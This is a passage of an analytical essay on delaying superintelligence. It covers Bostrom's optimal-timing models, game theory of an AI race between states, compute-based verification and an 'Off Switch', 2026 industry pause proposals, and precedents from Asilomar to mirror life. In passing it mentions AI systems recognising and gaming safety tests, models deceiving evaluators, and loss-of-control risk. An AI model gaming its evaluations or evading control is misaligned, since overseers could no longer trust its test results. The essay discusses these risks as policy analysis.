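Nick Bostrom has written the best-known arguments on both sides. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he estimated that every second's delay in colonising nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion possible human lives. He still concluded that safety mattered far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a one-year delay wastes only about a billionth of what humanity could have. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

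In the break-even test, this makes c practically zero. The delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 8% is then the better choice, at 0.915 compared with 0.900 for no delay. This conclusion holds only if possible future people count as much as living ones. Bostrom noted at the time that someone who cared only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of those people dying of old age first.

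Bostrom did that calculation 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

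The 97% threshold applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom then considers the case where people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
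|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended delay is longest when safety progress is slow but steady, because fast progress soon reduces the risk and a lack of progress leaves no reason to wait. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the recommendation for a 50% risk with no safety progress changes from "launch now" to "never launch", because most of the centuries they could gain count for little.

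One assumption makes these delays shorter than they should be. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% annual chance of dying. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year. For a 10% risk that falls by a fifth each year, his formula gives a delay of about five weeks. With a death rate of 0.8%, it gives about five years. The correct delay would be somewhat shorter than that, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

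In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to develop a superintelligent system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a burst of safety progress once the system exists, followed by diminishing returns. Researchers could then test the system itself, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with safety research.

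In Gan's model, whether developers pause matters much more than when they do. An early pause is usually better, because safety knowledge gained from a weak model also reduces the risk from every stronger one. A late pause does noticeably better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even when research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 30% if it begins at the start, and to 27% if it begins at the best time, month 9.

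Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes, turn into a permanent ban, or let computing power build up so that progress is dangerously sudden when the pause ends. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so readers can't use them to work out how much to add to r.

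### When waiting brings information

People who wait may learn whether the danger is real, and can then change their minds. This makes waiting especially valuable before an irreversible decision.

Suppose a town council is considering stocking a lake with a foreign fish that nobody could remove. There is an 80% chance that the fish will bring in $100,000 and a 20% chance that it will do $300,000 of damage. Stocking the lake now is worth $20,000 on average (0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000). If the council waits a year, it loses a tenth of the benefit but will learn from a study whether the fish is harmful. It will then stock the lake only if the fish is safe, which is worth $72,000 on average (0.8 × $90,000). Waiting is therefore worth $52,000 more on average, even though stocking the lake now would be better than never stocking it.

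If nobody does the study, waiting reduces the average to $12,000. Waiting also loses its advantage if the council could remove a harmful fish after a year, with only $30,000 of damage. Stocking the lake now would then be worth $74,000, and the council would learn whether the fish is harmful by watching the lake.

Economists disagree about how to model the risks of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks as time passes. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more productive technology can also do more harm.

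The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover the harms of AI only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 each year but does damage of 3 if it is harmful. A planner who could learn nothing from using it should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If a year of full use would reveal the harm, and the planner could then withdraw the AI, the planner should adopt it even if the chance of harm is nearly one in two. When the chance is above one in three, the first year loses value on average, but the planner accepts that loss for the chance of a safe second year.

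Gans's argument is strong for harms that people can notice and at least partly repair, such as misinformation or lost jobs. But when adoption is irreversible, his own model often supports a slower start. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversibility. Smaller incidents can still provide evidence about danger, as the July break-in did, and a complete halt to testing would remove some of that evidence.

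*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator about an irreversible technology, and may care less about the harm to others. The best policy in the worst case is a limit on how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The firm can go more slowly, and may do so if it has seen something worrying. Among the policies that are best in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

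This is more flexible than a pause with a fixed end date. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, he also replaces the launch date with a rule that developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Both approaches depend on tests that an AI system cannot recognise and game, and on a regulator willing to act on bad results.

### Future people, consent and guesswork

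In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom was dismayed to see Bostrom's 2026 paper come from someone who had done so much to draw attention to the risk of extinction. One of his complaints is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families and thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young care about the old and the old care about the young. But Haggstrom also cares about people who don't exist yet, and the calculation includes nothing that offsets this concern.

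Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of giving himself "deniability" by promising to consider future generations in later work. This is a little unfair, because the paper's subtitle refers to "Existing People" and Bostrom says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Haggstrom's complaint about substance is stronger, because counting future people can reduce c for a one-year delay from about 1% to about a billionth, which matters more than any realistic disagreement about safety research. A reader who cares about both living and future people will end up somewhere in between, and even a modest concern for the future favours a longer delay than Bostrom's tables show.

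A heart patient also consents to the operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey on that question, but the support for a pause "until safety is proven" suggests that many Americans would be reluctant.

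Consent does not automatically favour delay, however. A woman with a fatal illness has not agreed to wait for a treatment either, and a majority vote would still let some people risk the lives of others. But a launch that kills everyone would wrong people in a way that a delayed cure does not, so it is reasonable to hold those who want to launch to a higher standard. None of the models includes this difference, because they are based only on how good the outcomes are.

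The remaining objection is that the inputs are guesses. Jones's answer depends on whether the annual risk from AI is 1% or 2%, which nobody can tell, and Gan writes that the numbers in his scenario are not estimates. It would be foolish to use any of these models to set a launch date.

Such calculations are still useful for working out what someone has to believe to hold a position. A person who puts the risk at 10%, cares about future generations and opposes even a one-year delay must think that safety research would achieve almost nothing in that year, or that waiting is dangerous. A person who wants to wait fifty years must expect very slow progress on safety, or give little weight to the people who will die in the meantime compared with those not yet born.

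All of these models also assume that one authority can set the pace, whereas in reality rival companies and countries each set their own.

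## Whether restraint makes sense when rivals continue

Anyone thinking of holding back on AI has to consider what everyone else will do. A trawler captain has the same problem when she decides whether to stop fishing a cod stock that is close to collapse. She might think that the stock will collapse whatever anyone does, or that if she stays in port, another boat will take her share with a finer net. She might also fear that the other captains will get rich on the fish she left and buy up the harbour.

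People defend building frontier AI with three arguments, which they often conflate. The inevitability argument is that the technology will come whatever anyone chooses, so refusing it is pointless. The replaceability argument is that if someone stops, someone else, perhaps someone worse, will do their work. The rival argument is that whoever stops alone hands power to a competitor. Each argument needs different evidence, and the three are hard to reconcile. If an American halt would give China the lead, the decision to halt would change a great deal, which weakens the claim that the future is fixed.

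### Whether AI is inevitable

The best evidence for inevitability is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so people would have had telephones even if Bell had never been born. A technology therefore rarely depends on one person, but it might still be prevented if everyone able to build it decided not to.

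Stronger frontier models will keep arriving only if a fairly small group of executives, investors and officials keeps paying for them. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, and a few factories make virtually all of the best ones. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, but people on all sides accept that the industry is concentrated.

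"AI is inevitable" can also mean different things depending on the time span. If a machine smarter than people is possible, it is hard to believe that nobody will build one in the next thousand years, but much easier to believe that nobody will by 2030. Someone arguing for a delay has to defend only the claim about 2030, and a few years could matter a lot if researchers use them well.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, treats AI systems as artefacts that people design for purposes they choose. People remain responsible for the results, so when a hospital manager says that AI is coming to radiology, it is fair to ask who is deciding to buy it. Dignum is right about responsibility, but her view doesn't fully answer the argument that AI is inevitable. An outcome can result entirely from people's choices even if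 no single person can stop it, as in a traffic jam.

In a 2023 essay for *The Conversation*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, of the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued that the serious danger of AI is the slow loss of human abilities such as judgement, as people let software decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. That harm builds up through many separate decisions, and a bank can decline to automate its loan decisions even if stronger models are certain to appear. The inevitability argument is weakest about how AI is used, somewhat stronger about when it is built, and strong only about whether anyone will ever build it.

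### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" in a 1975 paper of that name. Some people who use it mean that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. One week each bandit steals one bowl. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no single bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. By the same reasoning, a researcher who helps thousands of colleagues build a dangerous model cannot treat her share of the harm as zero.

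Replaceability is a harder case, because the total harm stays the same if she leaves. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described a chemist called George who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. George needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the work further. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as a means of producing good outcomes and ignores that he would spend his days on work he finds abhorrent.

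Glover is less sympathetic to this kind of refusal. He discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn's rule that lies may come into the world, but not through him, and worries that such a rule can put a person's integrity ahead of what happens to the victims. If George's refusal leads to worse weapons, the people those weapons kill do not benefit from his integrity.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit challenged the excuse that a harm would have happened anyway. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but if that were a good excuse, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, if three AI companies each build a dangerous system because the other two would, each has the excuse, even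 though together they cause the resulting disaster. But Parfit's principle is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what one company should do when it cannot influence the others.

The excuse also assumes that a researcher who resigns is easily replaced, which people seldom check. Her employer hires the next-best candidate, who may be slower and who leaves a gap somewhere else. Barnett notes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. These people are hard to replace, so the excuse is weakest for them.

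Dario Amodei makes a version of the replaceability argument for a whole company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a carefully run Anthropic makes AI less dangerous than it would be without the company. He expects this to happen through a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

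The right comparison is with a world without Anthropic, but nobody can observe that world, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not a neutral judge of what it would be like. A new company also gives every existing company another competitor to outrun, so it does more than take a place that someone else would have filled. Amodei admits that there is "a real tension", because a company has the most influence when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the field.

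### When stopping becomes a state's own best choice

The argument that restraint is futile if rivals continue is strongest between countries. After the superintelligence statement of October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to test whether self-interested states have to keep racing.

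The paper's model has two states, each of which either pauses or races towards superintelligence. A state that gets there first has a 15% chance of losing control of the system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. Racing also makes a state faster. Two equally capable states each win half the time when they make the same choice, but under the paper's main settings a racer beats a pauser about 82% of the time.

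A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner keeps control, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In the harshest case W is 1, so the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. When W is 1, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is C times the drop from victory to defeat, so a C of 3 makes it three times as large.

If a state races while its rival pauses, it wins 82% of the time, and 85% of those wins are safe. With W at 1, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is 0.57 if C is 1. The table shows a state's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

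| The state's choice | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 3, rival pauses | C = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that most people have in mind when they call a moratorium impossible.

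When C is 3, each state does best by copying the other. If the rival pauses, pausing beats racing by 0.50 to 0.33, so neither has a reason to cheat on a joint pause. If the rival races, racing is the less bad choice. Both states would prefer to pause together, but the fear that the other will race stops them.

With these settings, a joint pause becomes stable once C passes about 1.6. Pausing alone while a rival keeps racing becomes the better choice at about 8.9. Many people would put human extinction above that, although they would also have to believe the 15% figure. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the threshold for a stable joint pause would fall to about 0.8, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could partly replace fear as a reason to pause.

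Having a lead also changes the calculation. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that it should pause once C passes about 1.4, even while the other races. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to 62%, but it avoids taking a 15% risk in a race it would probably win anyway. The state behind should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. The argument that a country must race because its rivals will is therefore weaker for a country with a long lead than for one that is level or behind. Americans who say that the United States is well ahead have a weaker case for also saying that it cannot slow down.

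The model favors pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the risk and that one of the states still builds superintelligence safely. If a pause only cut the risk from 15% to 10%, the threshold for a stable joint pause would rise, by the same arithmetic, from 1.6 to about 2.5. The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make pausing harder. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, though anyone can check the algebra.

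Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker, consisting mostly of polls, expert statements and the safety institutes created in 2023 and 2024. States act on what their leaders believe, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is behaving as if C were very low.

### What joint restraint would require

If the obstacle is trust, each side needs a way to check on the other. Barnett describes a system in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, use hardware that can detect forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it lets people build dangerous models below the limit. Each state would let its rivals verify all of this. People could go on using existing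 models, so states would give up much less under the arrangement.

The START treaties provide some precedent for verifying restraint between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI is harder to inspect in one important respect, because models, unlike missiles, are easy to copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may also run on only a few. Barnett therefore wants states to prevent the training of dangerous models, instead of trying to contain them afterwards.

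The limits on research are the most troubling part. Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is much milder than the totalitarian state Kurzweil feared, but scientists in most democracies would hate it, and governments could misuse it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the machinery for stopping AI an "Off Switch". They compare an Off Switch followed by a halt with three alternatives.

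| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt. The ratings also apply to a halt that works, and one that a country secretly broke would look worse. The medium rating in the first row is a useful admission, because a system that can stop everyone's AI also gives a great deal of power to whoever controls it. Barnett and Scher also accept that the halt might have to last for decades, which for people now middle-aged would be close to refusing the technology altogether.

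### Why the option may expire

A government that decides against restraint today may be unable to choose it later. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which it could lose that option. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and six as difficult to reverse. Only four are reversible, and three of those are political, such as a state's refusal to allow inspections.

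Limits on AI training would most predictably weaken as training methods improve. Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, the same training two years from now would take about 11,000 chips at the low estimate and about 28 at the high one. Inspectors could still find 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit in an office. Smuggling and techniques for spreading one training run over many small sites make detection even harder. Rules for human researchers will also matter much less if AI systems take over AI research.

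Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. By that reasoning it is never too soon to act, so it could justify almost any measure. But the measures he proposes are modest. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to China. None of these stops a company from training a model, and most would help a government that only wanted to catch smugglers. The case for them is much stronger than the case for an immediate halt, because it requires only some chance that governments will want to stop later.

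### What companies, employees and governments propose

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like Barnett, they asked for the ability to slow down, which people can support without agreeing on when to use it.

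The companies' leaders followed in September. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* OpenAI's position that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about deception from them. He came to favor slowing down after the Hugging Face break-in and after seeing AI's growing role in building its successors. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

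Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, whatever others did, and has since begun working with outside evaluators. The limits on pace would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree among themselves.

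The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The White House accord at the end of the month was also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

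On 30 November Amodei proposed a stronger measure, a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that it would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would delay development at the stage that worries Amodei most, but only briefly. Even a 90-day wait would have to apply to four successive models to add up to about one of the extra years he wanted in September.

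Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a different proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies required to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. Their proposal goes further than a fixed wait because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

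Amodei still opposes a general pause. In his November essay he calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies are trying to use the law against their competitors. He called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry makes regulation serve its own interests. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he had asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

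His question about permission is fair, and the evaluators show that a company can do some things alone. But a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so by itself, as both states do in the model when C is 3. The charge of capture is partly right. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, so rules requiring them might protect Anthropic from newcomers. A compulsory wait would instead give companies behind the leader 60 to 90 days to catch up. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, sensibly argues that the government should regulate AI without leaving Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

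In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they cannot all want Anthropic to do the same thing instead, but the charge of inconsistency doesn't depend on what they want.

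Governments have barely begun to reach agreement. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but gives neither country a way to check what the other is training. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control". Pope Leo XIV has gone much further and appealed for an end to "armed" competition over AI.

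### Principle or excuse

Most of the company leaders in this dispute favour conditional restraint, which means holding back only if others do the same. Few support unilateral restraint, which means holding back regardless of what others do.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of conditional restraint in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that someone who keeps the rules where nobody else does only makes himself a prey to others. The same is true in the middle range of the model, where a state that pauses alone does worse than one that races, and the rival's victory makes the world no safer. But Hobbes also held that people must seek peace wherever they can hope to get it, and must be willing to give up their freedom to fight when others will too. On his account, a company that waits for its rivals before restraining itself must also work to bring them to an agreement.

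The opposing answer is that making restraint depend on rivals is too convenient. If every company waits for the others to stop, each can go on for years earning money from work it says is dangerous. Its progress also gives the others a reason to hurry, which helps prevent the pause it is waiting for. Anthropic's February decision looks bad on this view, because a promise to pause alone was the only commitment that could have made it lose its lead regardless of what its rivals did.

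Both answers describe real cases, but they differ in what people do while they wait. A trawler captain who offers to stop fishing when the others do is believable if she votes for a quota and lets an inspector on board, but less so if she also orders a bigger boat. Anthropic has likewise given evaluators access and asked for a law that would bind it, but it has also continued to train stronger models.

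Amodei's opposition to a pause also depends less on rivals than it first appears. A joint pause that each side could verify would answer his worry about authoritarian states, but he would still have his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He would therefore probably reject a general pause even if every rival accepted one, and his conditional offer is only to slow down. He does promise unilateral restraint in one case, saying Anthropic would stop, whatever rivals did, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could hold him to this only if they knew in advance what evidence would change his mind.

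## Technologies that societies have declined or delayed

Rival scientists and rival states have jointly held back from technologies before, sometimes for decades. These cases are the best evidence on whether a joint delay in AI could work, although each differs from AI in important ways.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would splice DNA from animal viruses into them.

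The pause lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants, so a scientist who ignored them could lose funding. The agency relaxed most of them within a few years, once the danger looked smaller than people had feared.

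The pause itself did little to hinder research, but the rules were a greater burden. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, to get the containment the rules required. A small company called Genentech beat the team by building the gene chemically, a method the rules did not cover.

Asilomar is a good precedent for a short delay with a clear purpose, because the letter that began the pause also called for the meeting that would end it. It is a weaker precedent for AI in 2026, since few laboratories could do the work in 1974 and none had customers waiting.

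The organisers kept two subjects off the agenda, biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Both have their own history of restraint.

### Heritable genome editing

A person whose DNA was edited as an embryo can pass the change on to their descendants. CRISPR, a method developed in 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such edits cheap enough for an ordinary laboratory to attempt. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should edit human DNA only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable edits until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

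He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The twins had little to gain, because fertility clinics already had a safe way to stop a father with HIV from passing it on. Several American scientists had known about or suspected his plan, and none stopped him. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

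The norm therefore failed to prevent the first violation but may have deterred others. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Many countries ban it in their own law, and American law prevents the drug regulator from considering an application.

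Families have lost little through this restraint so far. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would help the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, for example because both have the same recessive disease. Demand would be much greater if editing could safely make children healthier or cleverer than their parents. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research heritable editing, so the norm against it may come under more pressure than He Jiankui put on it.

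### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, a rare case of unilateral restraint by a superpower. The United States did not give up much, because biological weapons work slowly, can infect the side that releases them, and added little to an arsenal that already included thousands of nuclear warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned states from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

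The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in an agency called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

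The convention has still made biological weapons programmes harder to run. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied such cases for AI Impacts, observes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no country openly has one today. A general who wants one has to hide it from the world and from most of his own government, which makes recruiting and testing harder. But signing the convention did not stop the Soviet Union from violating it for almost twenty years.

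The United States could tolerate cheating because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that stopped training frontier AI might have no equivalent protection if a rival continued in secret, so the verification measures that Barnett proposes matter much more for AI.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems might fail to fight it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

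In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned against creating mirror life. They also published a 299-page technical report and wrote that nobody should create mirror life without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it. The first author, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

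Mirror life did not exist in November 2026, when *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) said that scientists might be able to make it in 10 to 30 years. No research group is openly trying to make it, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Some of the parts are ready, including enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, according to *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. It calls for an international forum to set "red lines" well before anyone can cross them.

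So far, only the scientists' own choices and their funders' caution restrain work toward mirror cells. Some of those who issued the warning wrote in Think Global Health that this is not enough without durable policy. Proposals include a global moratorium on research aimed at creating mirror cells, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, and limits on selling long stretches of mirror DNA. An international working group, whose co-chairs include a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and the president of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, is drafting recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

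It is hard to decide where to draw the line. A cell needs ribosomes, the complicated structures that assemble its proteins, and nobody has yet made a synthetic one that works well enough to run a cell. A mirror ribosome could make useful drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher, told BBC Science Focus that he would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, wants the line drawn well short of the final disaster, so that a slight breach would not endanger the world.

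Some scientists think the danger of mirror bacteria is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a much worse problem. He may be right, and researchers can test much of this without building a mirror organism, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Scientists lose little by waiting in the meantime. Oehm points out that they can develop mirror molecules, which are useful and fairly safe, without making mirror bacteria, which are dangerous and not very useful.

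Mirror life is an unusually easy case of restraint, and it is weaker evidence than it seems that societies can refuse a technology. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so nobody has had to decide against building one.

### Nuclear power and the price of caution

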